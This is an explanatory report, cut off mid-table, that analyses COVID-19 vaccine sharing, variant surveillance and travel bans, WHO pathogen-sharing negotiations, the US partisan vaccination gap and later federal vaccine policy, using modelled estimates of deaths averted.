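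In early 2022, when doses were no longer scarce, 34 of the 92 countries had still vaccinated less than 10% of their people. Gavi says money for delivery had come too slowly. With more funding and support, 28 of the 34 later passed 10%, and Ethiopia, Zambia, Tanzania and Côte d'Ivoire reached 30% or more. Given time and money, their health services could vaccinate many more people than they had in 2021.

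Progress was still slow. Gozzi and colleagues report that only one low-income country in ten had reached 40% coverage by October 2022. Lower demand was part of the reason. Hannah Lewis and colleagues pooled blood surveys from across Africa and estimated that 65% of people there had antibodies by the third quarter of 2021, mostly from infection. Young people who had already had the virus had less reason to get vaccinated.

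In most low-income countries, the supply of doses therefore limited vaccination until about autumn 2021, and delivery and demand limited it from early 2022. Sending more doses in spring 2021 would have helped Ghana or Rwanda more than Congo, which also needed help to use them.

### What fairer sharing would have saved

Watson and colleagues estimate that 41 of the countries eligible for free COVAX doses missed the 20% vaccination target, and that meeting it would have averted another 156,900 deaths in the first year of vaccination. Just over half of those deaths were in low-income countries, where vaccines would have averted 45% more deaths than they did. Meeting WHO's 40% target in every country would have averted another 599,300 deaths worldwide and increased the number averted in low-income countries by 111%. These percentages are high partly because vaccines had averted only about 180,000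 deaths in low-income countries, compared with 19.8 million worldwide.

Moore, Hill and colleagues found a larger benefit in *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing on the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022). They simulated 152 countries pooling all their doses from the start of 2021 and dividing them according to how many people in each country remained unvaccinated. In the simulation, this averted 1.3 million deaths.

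| | Watson and colleagues (40% target) | Moore and colleagues (full sharing) |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Extra doses for countries below 40% | Same total, redistributed |
| Timing | Each country's actual rollout, scaled up | Equal access from January 2021 |
| Deaths where records are missing | Estimates from *The Economist* | Estimates from IHME |
| New variants | Arrive when they actually did | Arrive later if fewer people are infected |
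| Deaths in high-income countries | Almost unchanged | 22% higher |
| Net deaths averted | 599,300 | 1.3 million |

Timing probably explains much of the difference. Watson and colleagues scale up a country's rollout without changing its start date. Zambia, for example, still gives its first dose in mid-April 2021, four months after the United States. Gozzi and colleagues tested timing separately in 20 poorer countries. Starting on the same day as the United States, with no extra doses, would have averted between 6% and 50% of deaths up to October 2021, depending on the country. Matching the American pace of vaccination would have averted 54% to 94%, but many of those countries could not have delivered doses that fast.

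The different death estimates do not explain the gap. Moore and colleagues' simulation of actual events produces about 133 deaths per 100,000 people by the end of 2021, or roughly 10 million in all, compared with about 18 million in Watson and colleagues' model. Moore and colleagues' treatment of variants is hard to defend. They assume that more contagious variants appear once enough people have been infected, so preventing infections delays them. In their model, if rich countries had also kept restrictions longer to make up for the doses they gave away, Delta would never have appeared and sharing would have averted about 3.6 million deaths. But Delta was already in samples taken in India in October 2020, before any country had vaccines to share. The 3.6 million estimate is therefore much too high, and the 1.3 million estimate is probably somewhat too high.

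Both teams also assume that countries could have delivered the extra doses and that people would have accepted them. On the other hand, both simulations stop in December 2021, so they leave out unvaccinated people who caught Omicron in 2022.

A third estimate is far higher. Bell, Brassel and colleagues (2022), in *Estimates of the Global Burden of COVID-19*, calculate that 40% coverage in the 92 countries would have averted 5.2 million more excess deaths in 2021, about half of all the deaths in Watson and colleagues' model for those countries. Bell and colleagues use a simple linear calculation instead of simulating the epidemic, and several of them worked for AstraZeneca, so their figure deserves less weight.

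Rich countries could have shared vaccines without leaving their own old people unprotected. Moore and colleagues found large gains if countries began sharing once they had offered two doses to everyone aged 65 and over. Waiting until they had reached everyone over 40 lost most of the benefit, because by then the virus had infected much of the population in poorer countries.

Researchers at Imperial College London, in work the COVAX Facility commissioned, estimated that COVAX doses still averted 2.7 million deaths in lower-income countries by the end of 2022. Only 857,000 of those were in 2021. The $12 billion from donors comes to about $4,400 per death averted, not counting what the countries themselves spent on delivery. The estimate includes all deaths averted by COVAX doses, although some countries would have found other vaccines without COVAX. Low-income countries had few alternatives,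 since COVAX supplied 82% of the doses they received in 2021.

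## Sequencing variants and the cost of reporting them

In November 2021, when most people in Africa had not yet had a first dose of vaccine, scientists in Botswana and South Africa found a new variant and reported it within days. Other governments responded by banning flights from southern Africa. Finding the variant so quickly was a technical success, but whether the next country reports what it finds depends partly on how it expects other governments to respond.

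### How genomic surveillance works

Genomic surveillance means reading the genomes of viruses from many patients to see how the virus is changing. A laboratory takes a sample of positive tests, uses PCR to copy the viral genome in short overlapping pieces, and reads the genetic letters of each piece. Software lines the pieces up against the original Wuhan genome, which is about 30,000 letters long, and lists the differences. The virus picks up roughly two lasting changes a month, so genomes that share several unusual changes probably have a recent common ancestor. Scientists group related genomes into lineages under the Pango naming system, and WHO gives Greek letters to the most worrying lineages.

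A laboratory has to sequence enough samples to notice a new variant. If the variant causes a share *p* of infections and the laboratory sequences *n* random samples, the chance of finding it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a variant causes 1% of infections, a country that sequences 50 samples a week has about a 40% chance of finding it that week, and one that sequences 500 has a 99% chance.

Most laboratories shared their results through GISAID, a database scientists created in 2008 for influenza. Users register under their own names and agree to credit the laboratories that supplied the data. Scientists had sequenced nearly 1.3 million complete coronavirus genomes by the end of April 2021, according to *Temporal-Geographical Dispersion of SARS-CoV-2 Spike Glycoprotein Variant Lineages and Their Functional Prediction*. GISAID's collection held 9.49 million on 22 March 2022, the date of the version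 that McLaughlin, Montoya and colleagues (2025) downloaded for *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions*.

Coverage was very uneven. Canada, with about 0.5% of the world's people, had supplied 3% of those genomes. Gangavarapu, Abdo and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptic spread of SARS-CoV-2 undermined targeted travel restrictions*, report that countries in Western Asia sequenced less than 1% of their cases in 2021. But a country did not need to be rich to sequence well. South Africa had strong laboratories, partly because of its long fight against HIV and tuberculosis. Its scientists identified 16 local lineages from 1,365 genomes in the first wave, according to *The Impact of SARS-CoV-2 Lineages (Variants) and COVID-19 Vaccination*.

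Britain set up a national sequencing consortium in spring 2020. That December, officials investigating why infections in Kent had kept rising during a lockdown found that a single lineage accounted for much of the growth. Scientists traced it back to samples from September. The government announced the variant, later called Alpha, on 14 December, and by Christmas dozens of countries had barred travellers from Britain.

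### Omicron day by day

Alpha had a small deletion in its spike gene. One widely used PCR kit tests for three of the virus's genes, and the deletion made the kit miss the spike gene while still detecting the other two. Delta mostly lacked the deletion, and Alpha was rare in South Africa. So when more tests there began to miss the spike gene in November 2021, laboratories sequenced those samples first.

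Most of the dates below come from Viana, Moyo and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa*.

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 November | Botswana takes samples from four foreign visitors on a diplomatic mission |
| 15 November | A private South African laboratory notices more tests missing the spike gene |
| 17 to 19 November | Laboratories in both countries sequence the new variant |
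| 23 November | Scientists upload Botswana's sequences to GISAID |
| 24 November | The lineage receives the name B.1.1.529, and South Africa notifies WHO |
| 25 November | South Africa announces the variant, and Britain announces a flight ban that evening |
| 26 November | WHO names the variant Omicron, and Canada and others restrict travel |
| 27 November | England confirms its first case |
| 16 December | 87 countries have detected the variant |

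Viana and colleagues estimate that the sampled Omicron viruses had a common ancestor around 9 October, so the variant had probably spread for about six weeks before anyone noticed. The world had a warning less than a week after laboratories sequenced it.

The bans came at the start of southern Africa's summer tourist season. South African tourism businesses reported losing about a billion rand (more than $60 million) in cancelled bookings within two days. The full cost is hard to isolate because some travellers would have cancelled anyway after hearing about the variant. The bans also disrupted research. Tulio de Oliveira, who led one of the South African sequencing centres, warned that his laboratories could run out of chemicals because so few flights were arriving.

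### Whether the bans delayed the spread

In *Genomic assessment of invasion dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1*, Tsui, McCrone and colleagues (2023) used 115,622 genomes to reconstruct how the variant reached England. They identified at least 6,455 separate introductions. Eight of these led to more than 60% of the English genomes in the study, and six of the eight probably arrived before Britain's ban took effect. Three may have arrived before the South African laboratory noticed anything unusual. Infected travellers also increasingly came from countries that the ban did not cover. The study did not estimate how many infections the ban prevented.

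McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that Canada's restrictions on travel from southern Africa prevented 664 Omicron cases out of about 1.4 million, or 0.05%. Before the restrictions, only about 3% of the introductions that led to further spread of Omicron's main early lineage came from southern Africa. Most came from the United States. Gangavarapu and colleagues compare many countries in a preprint and find that Omicron typically arrived 10 days before travel restrictions. Their comparison covers only countries with good sequencing and heavy travel from the source.

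Partial travel bans gain little time because infections grow exponentially. If infections abroad double every three days, stopping 3% of infected travellers delays the epidemic's arrival by about three hours, stopping half delays it by three days, and stopping 90% delays it by ten days.

Defenders of the bans reply that governments had to act before they knew any of this. When Britain announced its restrictions, only four countries had uploaded Omicron sequences, and nobody knew how deadly the variant was. Britain was giving well over half a million booster doses a day by mid-December, so delaying the variant's spread by even a week would have protected several million more people before the peak.

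Other bans also seem to have worked better. *Should international borders re-open?* estimates that Australia's early restrictions cut infected arrivals from China by 94% in the first half of 2020. New Zealand still required arriving travellers to quarantine when Omicron appeared, and *Tracing the international arrivals of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variants* reports that the variant's first form entered the community only a few times. McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that Canada's ban on flights from Britain prevented about 265,000 Alpha cases, and its ban on flights from India about 700,000 Delta cases.

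The Canadian estimates are probably much too high. Canada had only about 490,000 Delta cases, so the model implies that without the ban it would have had well over twice as many. The model treats each prevented outbreak as independent, although outbreaks compete for the same susceptible people. A government facing that many cases would also probably have tightened domestic rules. The paper calls the figures an upper bound. Still, the evidence supports restrictions that start early, cover most routes and include quarantine. Most Omicron bans did none of this. Imposing them on 26 November was a defensible guess, but keeping them for weeks after the variant had appeared on several continents was not.

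### The first genome

Scientists can also face punishment at home. On 3 January 2020, China's National Health Commission told laboratories not to publish anything about the new disease without permission. The Associated Press later reported that several government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome but officials withheld it for more than a week.

Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, had the sequence by 5 January. He warned the authorities and submitted the genome to GenBank, an American public database, which did not release it immediately. On 10 January he let Edward Holmes, a colleague in Australia, post it on a public website. Two days later the authorities ordered Zhang's laboratory to close for "rectification", according to the *South China Morning Post*. In 2024 he camped outside another laboratory after his institution told his team to leave. The institution said the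 building needed renovation and that it had offered him other space.

Chinese officials had some reason to check the finding before announcing it, but publishing the sequence would have let others help check it. The delay may have set tests and vaccines back by about a week.

### Why a country might stay silent

An example with invented numbers, of which only the relative sizes matter, shows the incentive problem. Suppose a country that reports a variant loses 5 from travel bans and gains 1 from foreign help with the outbreak, while other countries gain 20 from the early warning. If the country stays silent and someone else finds the variant, it still loses 5 from the bans, gets no help and loses another 2 in reputation. Other countries then gain only 10 because the warning comes late.

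| What happens | Country with the variant | Other countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reports at once | −4 | +20 | +16 |
| It stays silent and nobody else finds the variant in time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It stays silent and another country finds the variant | −7 | +10 | +3 |

Reporting is best for the world, but the country does better by staying silent if the chance of discovery is below 4/7, or about 57%. For Omicron the chance was probably higher, since Hong Kong detected the variant in a traveller from South Africa at almost the same time. Anyone who must report their own bad news faces a similar choice, including an AI company after a dangerous incident. Fewer travel bans, compensation, more sequencing elsewhere or penalties for silence would make reporting more attractive.

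Gangavarapu and colleagues warn, as many scientists did in 2021, that travel bans may discourage countries from reporting variants. There is little evidence that this has happened. South African scientists went on to report two more Omicron lineages, BA.4 and BA.5, in 2022. China shared little data during its huge wave that winter, but it had also withheld information in January 2020, long before the Omicron bans. Deliberate silence is also hard to detect, because a government that fears bad news can sequence fewer samples and appear to lack the money to do more.

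The evidence is clearer that countries withhold samples when they expect nothing in return. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending WHO samples of H5N1 bird flu, because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The dispute led to the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011, under which manufacturers that receive flu samples through WHO's network promise benefits such as a share of their pandemic vaccines. The framework does not cover genetic sequences, although Moderna needed only a sequence to design its COVID-19 vaccine.

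### New rules on reporting and sharing

The International Health Regulations already require countries to notify WHO within 24 hours of deciding that an event might be an international emergency. They also require governments to justify travel restrictions with scientific evidence. But WHO can't punish a country that breaks either rule, and many governments ignored its advice against the Omicron travel bans.

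Countries agreed in 2024 to amend the Regulations. The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025, but the United States rejected them. They create a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and commit countries to improving access to medical products and finance. They do not penalize unjustified travel bans or automatically compensate the countries that suffer them.

The World Health Assembly adopted a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, on 20 May 2025. *The Pandemic Agreement on Hold* (Morich, 2026) explains that countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS). The annex would link the sharing of dangerous pathogens and their sequences to a share of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give WHO access to a target of 20% of their production,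 at least half of it donated. If every vaccine maker had done this in 2021, WHO would have had about 1.7 billion of the 8.3 billion doses given by early December. That is twice what COVAX delivered to lower-income countries that year.

Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for the annex, and Reuters' *WHO delays pandemic treaty amid pathogen-sharing dispute* (2026) reported that this cast doubt on when the treaty could take effect. After a ninth round of talks that November, they were aiming to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) adds that they planned three more rounds between January and March.

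### Anonymous access or guaranteed benefits

The main dispute is whether people should be allowed to download sequences anonymously. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want this. Developing countries object that they would have to share their data with no guarantee of receiving the vaccines that companies make from it. They distrust voluntary promises because rich countries hoarded vaccines in 2021. South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System Implementing the Equal Footing Requirement* (2026), from an organisation of developing countries, argues that the annex cannot oblige governments to share while leaving companies free to opt out.

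Identifying users would also make the rules easier to enforce. The Brussels Times' *Open access or open extraction* points out that a drug company could download a sequence anonymously and leave no record. Scientists and campaigners in Down To Earth's *Civil society, scientists raise alarm over safety gaps in WHO pandemic pact* (2026) add that anonymous access would make it harder to trace anyone who misused data on dangerous pathogens.

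Supporters of open access mainly care about speed. Within days of Holmes's post, anyone could design a test or a vaccine without signing a contract. If downloading a sequence created an obligation to give away products, companies might wait for legal advice or work on something else. A country also loses its bargaining power over a sequence quickly, because other countries can sequence the virus from their own patients once it spreads. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, accepts the aim of fairer access but thinks that trading access for pathogens is a flawed way to achieve it.

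GISAID's record suggests that registration alone does little harm. It required users to identify themselves and still collected millions of genomes, and scientists named the Omicron lineage one day after the upload from Botswana. But Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty* notes that GISAID's restrictive terms have drawn criticism. GISAID also did not ask users to give up part of their production, so its success is weak evidence about whether companies would accept a contract with that requirement.

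Third World Network, a group sympathetic to developing countries, reports that negotiators had become open to making users accept a data agreement, possibly a legally binding one. They had not agreed whether it should include benefit-sharing or whether users must register. Requiring users to register and negotiating production shares directly with manufacturers would preserve most of the speed of open access, but would guarantee benefits only if enough manufacturers signed.

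Countries also disagree about when to share pathogens and when benefits should begin. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that many developed countries want governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. Others want to assess the risk first, because scientists may find such a pathogen in a remote animal population where it threatens nobody yet. Some developed countries also want access to pathogens that cause smaller emergencies, without promising products in return at that stage. On those terms, a country with an outbreak like Congo's Ebola epidemic could share its virus and receive nothing. One delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan that, without benefits at early stages, "we will not be able to take obligations" to share.

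Even a generous annex would only partly solve the incentive problem. WHO would distribute the products according to risk and need, so a poor country could expect about the same share whether it or a neighbour had reported the virus. The country that reported first would still bear the cost of any travel bans.

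## Vaccine refusal and the partisan gap

When Omicron reached the United States in December 2021, every adult there had been able to get a free vaccine for more than seven months. About a quarter had not taken a dose, and KFF's surveys show that this share barely changed after September 2021. Production, regulation and delivery were no longer obstacles, so the United States is the clearest case of a working tool limited by uptake. However, not everyone without a dose had refused one. Only 61% of uninsured adults under 65 had been vaccinated, and some of the rest may have feared a bill or been unable to take time off work.

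### Uptake by party and county

In a KFF poll of September 2021, 90% of Democrats, 68% of independents and 58% of Republicans said they had received at least one dose, according to Advisory Board (2021). Racial gaps had narrowed by then, but the partisan gap had not. International Business Times reports a similar result from Pew a month earlier, with 86% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans vaccinated. In KFF's later surveys, the figures were 91% and 66%.

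Republicans and people who leaned Republican made up 41% of adults but 60% of the unvaccinated, according to KFF's *Unvaccinated Adults are Now More Than Three Times as Likely to Lean Republican than Democratic* (2021). Party was a better predictor of vaccination than age, race, education or insurance status.

Official vaccination records avoid a problem with polls, which is that people may change their answers to match their party. KFF's *The Red/Blue Divide in COVID-19 Vaccination Rates* combines those records with each county's vote in the 2020 presidential election. In April 2021, about 23% of residents were fully vaccinated in counties that voted for Joe Biden, compared with 21% in counties that voted for Donald Trump. By early July the figures were about 47% and 35%, and by mid-September they were 53% and 40%.

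The partisan gap in vaccination rates opened as the vaccine shortage ended. While doses were scarce, Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning counties both had more willing people than doses, so reluctance made little difference to how many people were vaccinated. Once supply exceeded demand, willingness limited the number of vaccinations.

### Deaths among Republican and Democratic voters

Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules had up to three times the death rate of Democratic-leaning counties between October 2020 and February 2021, according to *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability*. Few people had been vaccinated by then, so vaccine refusal can't explain the difference. County figures also can't show whether the people who died were Republicans.

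*Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters* (Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz, 2023) studied individuals instead. It linked 538,159 deaths in Florida and Ohio between 2018 and 2021 to voter records from 2017. It used deaths in 2018 and 2019 to calculate expected deaths for each combination of county, party and age group, then compared these with actual deaths during the pandemic. The table gives deaths above the expected number, with 95% intervals in brackets.

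| | Republican voters | Democratic voters | Adjusted difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 to March 2021, before all adults were eligible for vaccines | 19.4% | 18.8% | −0.9 (−2.5 to 0.3) |
| April to December 2021, after all adults were eligible | 25.8% | 18.1% | 7.7 (6.0 to 9.3) |

The last column compares voters of similar age in the same state and week, so it may not equal the difference between the first two. Before vaccines were open to everyone, Republicans and Democrats had about the same rate of excess deaths. Afterwards, excess deaths were 43% higher among Republicans. The gap was largest in counties with low vaccination rates and almost absent in counties with the highest rates.

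A modest difference in vaccination rates could produce a gap of this size. Suppose a vaccine prevents 90% of deaths, and 95% of older Democrats and 87% of older Republicans take it. Of every 1,000 people in each group who would have died without vaccines, 145 Democrats and 217 Republicans would still die, making the Republican toll about 50% higher.

But the study does not prove that differences in vaccination caused the gap, because its data did not include causes of death or whether each person had been vaccinated (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). If Republicans had been in worse health throughout, the gap should have appeared in the first year too. A difference that grew during 2021 is harder to rule out. For example, Republicans may have stopped taking other precautions sooner, or Delta may have been especially dangerous to people with conditions more common among Republicans.

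Elder and O'Brian (2026), in *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA*, give a reason to take this possibility seriously. They followed Americans born mostly between 1977 and 1982. Liberals and conservatives were about equally healthy in 2008–2009, but by 2016–2018 the most conservative were the least healthy. Roughly half of this gap arose because people who became conservative were less healthy than those who became liberal. Between 2020 and 2022 conservatives were also more likely to die of disease, and COVID-19 accounted for only part of the difference.

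Most of the gap in excess death rates between Republicans and Democrats came from Ohio, and Florida had no statistically significant difference over the whole pandemic. Among people aged 65 to 74, Democrats had the higher excess death rate. An earlier version of the paper, *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, estimated a gap of 10.4 points after vaccines became widely available, so the size of the gap depends on the method. The timing and the county pattern make it likely that lower vaccine uptake killed more Republicans than Democrats, but two states are too few to estimate how many more died nationally.

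### How many deaths vaccination could have prevented

KFF and the Peterson Center on Healthcare estimated in 2022 that vaccination could have prevented 234,000 American deaths between June 2021 and March 2022. In outline, they multiplied the estimated number of unvaccinated adults who died of COVID-19 by the vaccines' effectiveness against death. For example, if 1,000 unvaccinated adults died and two doses would have prevented 90% of those deaths, they would count 900 as preventable.

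*Estimating Vaccine-Preventable COVID-19 Deaths Under Counterfactual Vaccination Scenarios in the United States*, by Zhong, Kshirsagar and colleagues at Brown University and Microsoft, gives a larger total. It assumes that demand never slowed, so each state keeps vaccinating at its own peak rate until every adult has been vaccinated (Managed Healthcare Executive). At the national peak in spring 2021, about 4 million Americans were getting a dose in a single day (Michigan Public, 2022). Keeping up those state peak rates would have prevented 318,981 of the 641,305 deaths between January 2021 and April 2022, or about half.

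No large country has vaccinated every adult. In the model, vaccination prevents 225,427 deaths if states stop at 90% of adults, and about 178,000 if they stop at 85%. The last 15% of adults account for 44% of the model's estimate for full vaccination, and they are the people least likely to agree to it. A policy that persuaded one in ten unvaccinated adults, all at average risk, would have prevented about 23,000 of KFF's 234,000 deaths.

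Some unvaccinated people had also caught the virus already, so a vaccine would have helped them less. But KFF's method leaves out the infections that vaccination would have prevented in other people. Both totals are reasonable estimates of the harm from incomplete vaccination, but they are little help in estimating how much of that harm a government could have prevented. That depends on why people refused and what would have changed their minds.

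### Why people refused

Some of the distrust began before the pandemic. A review, *Exploring the influence of electoral political orientation on health outcomes*, includes a study with data from 2005 to 2012 in which Republicans were less likely than Democrats to get a flu vaccine. Elder and O'Brian find that people on the right trust their own doctors less and are less willing to seek care for problems unrelated to COVID-19. But their opinion data were collected after the pandemic began, so the fight over COVID-19 may have caused some of that distrust.

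Partisan cues probably widened the gap. In a 2021 experiment by Sophia Pink and colleagues, unvaccinated Republicans who saw Republican politicians endorse the vaccine reported 7% higher intentions to get it than those who saw Democrats endorse it. But politicians had limited influence over their voters. When Trump recommended the vaccines at a rally in Alabama that August, part of the crowd booed, even though his administration had paid for much of their development.

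Misinformation contributed too, but falsehoods may have mattered less than misleading coverage of true events. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) combined experiments with data on what Americans saw on Facebook. They estimated that vaccine-sceptical posts that fact-checkers had not flagged reduced intentions to get vaccinated 46 times as much as flagged misinformation did, mainly because far more people saw them. One of the most widely viewed was an accurate newspaper report about a doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. Readers could easily infer that the vaccine had killed him, which nobody had established. The estimate is for intentions, some of which would have changed anyway before people made a decision.

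The vaccines caused rare harms. In April 2021 American regulators paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine for ten days after six women, out of nearly 7 million recipients, developed unusual blood clots. The mRNA vaccines caused heart inflammation in roughly one in 10,000 boys aged 16 and 17 after the second dose, and most recovered quickly. Such risks made hesitation more reasonable for a healthy teenager than for a man of 70, whose risk from the virus was far greater. These risks alone can't explain why Republicans and Democrats of the same age made different choices.

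Mandates, which some blame for hardening resistance, did not create the partisan divide, though they may have prolonged it. The gap in vaccination rates between Biden and Trump counties had already reached about 12 points in July 2021, two months before President Biden announced a vaccination requirement for large employers. By September 2023, most Republicans did not trust the CDC or the FDA on vaccines, according to a KFF poll reported by BenefitsPRO (2023). A third of all adults said they would definitely not get that autumn's vaccine.

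Early partisan cues, combined with existing distrust, best fit the timing of the partisan gap. Misinformation and fear of side effects gave people reasons to refuse, which were more persuasive to those who already distrusted the officials recommending the vaccine.

### What raised uptake

Reminders worked on people who were willing to be vaccinated but had not yet gotten a shot. Early in 2021, Hengchen Dai and colleagues texted patients of a Los Angeles health system who had just become eligible, and a first reminder raised vaccination by 3.6 percentage points. That summer, Nathaniel Rabb and colleagues sent messages to more than 140,000 people in Rhode Island who were still unvaccinated and found no detectable effect.

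Payments had a similar record. Pol Campos-Mercade and colleagues offered Swedes about $24 and raised the vaccination rate by 4.2 percentage points, from about 72%. Mireille Jacobson and colleagues offered $10 or $50 to unvaccinated Californians on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and found no overall increase in vaccination. The Swedish trial included unvaccinated people soon after they became eligible, while the Californians had already passed up a free vaccine for some time.

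Trusted messengers could reach some sceptics. Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues found that Czechs thought only about half of doctors trusted the vaccines, when about 90% did. Telling people the true figure raised vaccination by about 4 percentage points, and the effect lasted for nine months. In the United States, Bradley Larsen and colleagues made a YouTube advertisement from Fox News footage of Trump recommending the vaccine and showed it in about 1,000 randomly chosen counties. They estimate that the advertisement led to about 104,000 additional vaccinations at less than a dollar each, but this was only about 100 per county.

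Compulsion had the largest effects, at least in Europe. In 2021 France, Italy and Germany began requiring proof of vaccination, recovery or a negative test to enter places such as restaurants. Miquel Oliu-Barton and colleagues estimate that by the end of the year these requirements had raised the share of people vaccinated by 13 percentage points in France, 10 in Italy and 6 in Germany. They also estimate that the French requirement prevented about 4,000 deaths.

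Thirteen points is about half the share of American adults who were unvaccinated. If a similar rule had persuaded half of them before June 2021, it might have prevented close to 120,000 of the 234,000 deaths in KFF's estimate. Scaling the number of deaths prevented in France to the US population gives only about 20,000. That is probably too low, because the United States had more unvaccinated old people. But 120,000 is certainly too high, because such rules take months to work and the young people who are most likely to want to go to restaurants gain less from vaccination.

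American mandates may also have worked less well. Stephen Rains and Adam Richards (2024) compared states that imposed vaccine mandates with states that banned them, and found no effect on COVID-19 vaccination and lower uptake of boosters and flu vaccines in the mandate states. States chose their own policies, so other differences may have affected the results, but the finding supports the worry that compulsion reduces trust. The Supreme Court blocked the national rule for large employers in January 2022, so its effect was never fully tested.

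By early October 2021, Portugal had fully vaccinated about 85% of its whole population, compared with about 56% in the United States. A naval officer, Henrique Gouveia e Melo, ran the campaign in uniform and kept politicians out of it, and no major party opposed vaccination. A severe wave in January 2021 also gave people a reason to hurry, and the country required certificates for some indoor dining that summer. But Portuguese parents had long vaccinated nearly all their children, so the public already accepted vaccines. American officials could have copied the campaign's organisation more easily than they could have built that acceptance.

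Better policy in 2021 could thus have prevented tens of thousands of American deaths, but probably not hundreds of thousands. Low uptake resulted partly from governance failures and partly from distrust that predated the vaccines and limited what policy could achieve.

### How politics reached vaccine policy and research

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had led an anti-vaccine organisation, became health secretary in February 2025. In May he announced that the government no longer recommended COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. In June he dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's panel of vaccine advisers, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), and chose replacements.

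On 5 August 2025 Kennedy's department cancelled about $500 million of mRNA vaccine projects. Kennedy also ruled out new mRNA projects (Cancryn and Goodman, 2026, *CDC vaccine committee drops push to stop recommending mRNA Covid-19 shots*). He argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections and that the money should go to vaccines that keep working as viruses mutate. Protection against infection did fade within months, particularly against Omicron, but protection against death lasted longer. The cancellation also gave up the speed of mRNA vaccine development, which is the technology's main advantage in a pandemic.

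In October 2025 the CDC stopped advising COVID-19 vaccination for anyone and left the choice to patients, as AP's *CDC Drops COVID-19 Vaccine Recommendations, Lets Patients Decide* reports. Some of the new advisers wanted to go further and end all recommendations for mRNA vaccines. Cancryn and Goodman report that the advisers shelved the plan in March 2026 because officials feared it would hurt Republicans in the midterm elections. Most Americans, including many of Kennedy's supporters, strongly favoured vaccines.

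Later that month a federal judge suspended the new appointments and the panel's changes to the childhood schedule. The judge found that Kennedy had acted unlawfully, according to PhillyVoice's *Who should get flu, COVID or RSV shots this fall?* (2026). The government appealed, and on 6 October appeal judges questioned the legal basis for the order, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. In November the panel was still suspended. The CDC was accepting nominations for new members, but UA.News' *Three measles-related deaths reported in the US* says the appointments could take months or years.

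Federal advice has moved back towards vaccination. CDC's *2026-2027 COVID-19 Vaccination Guidance for People Who Are Not Immunocompromised* (2026), dated 23 September, recommends a vaccine for every adult and leaves the decision for most children to parents and doctors. It calls some of these uses "off-label", meaning the FDA has not approved the vaccine for them. Medical societies have published their own recommendations, so doctors now have several sets of advice to choose from.

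CIDRAP's *A vaccine injury initiative, a contested hepatitis B trial* describes the department's plans, announced on 8 October, for a clinic for people who fall ill after vaccination and for payments to doctors who report such illnesses. Better reporting could reveal real harms. But an illness that follows a vaccination may have another cause, and paying for reports would increase their number even if the vaccines had not become more dangerous.

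The technology has recovered faster than the advisory system. On 5 August 2026, exactly a year after the cancellation, the FDA approved Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine. That month Moderna and Merck also announced that a personalised mRNA cancer vaccine had succeeded in a large trial, according to BioSpace's *After a brief storm of political headwinds, mRNA is back*. Asianet Newsable's *BNTX, NVAX, MRNA Lead Vaccine Rally* reports that the National Cancer Institute, part of the same government, planned to start a partnership on personalised cancer vaccines in December.

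Vaccines for future pandemics depend more on public money than flu and cancer vaccines do, because they lack regular buyers. Erin Abramsohn, a former CDC official, estimates in Truthout's *Experts Sound the Alarm* that the National Institutes of Health has ended or suspended $2.3 billion in grants for research on COVID-19, vaccines and pandemic preparedness.

Most private insurers don't have to offer an approved vaccine free until ACIP recommends it, and the panel cannot meet. International Business Times UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* describes a 63-year-old man with asthma who was billed $40 for Moderna's flu vaccine because his insurer did not cover it without a recommendation. If ACIP does not recommend that vaccine before January 2027, insurers may not have to cover it in full until January 2029.

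## How many deaths each kind of failure caused

KFF and the Peterson Center estimated that incomplete vaccination caused up to 234,000 deaths in the United States in ten months. Researchers have also estimated the deaths caused by slow vaccine development, poor delivery and late lockdowns. The estimates range from tens of thousands to 11 million, partly because researchers considered different changes in different places.

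### A vaccine in 100 days

The largest estimate concerns the speed of vaccine development. In *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024) estimated how many fewer people would have died if vaccination had begun 100 days after researchers published the virus's genome. They extended the model Watson and colleagues had used (Barnsley and Watson worked on both studies) and applied it to 180 countries and territories, again without China.

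The team simulated moving each country's whole vaccination campaign 232 days earlier, so that the first dose comes on 20 April 2020 instead of 8 December. Each country still vaccinates at its actual pace, and its restrictions slow the virus as they did in reality. In the simulation, 8.33 million fewer people die by the end of 2021 (95% interval 7.70 to 8.68 million), which is 57% of the excess deaths in that period.

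| Countries by income | Deaths averted (millions) | Deaths averted per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1.33 | 1.10 |
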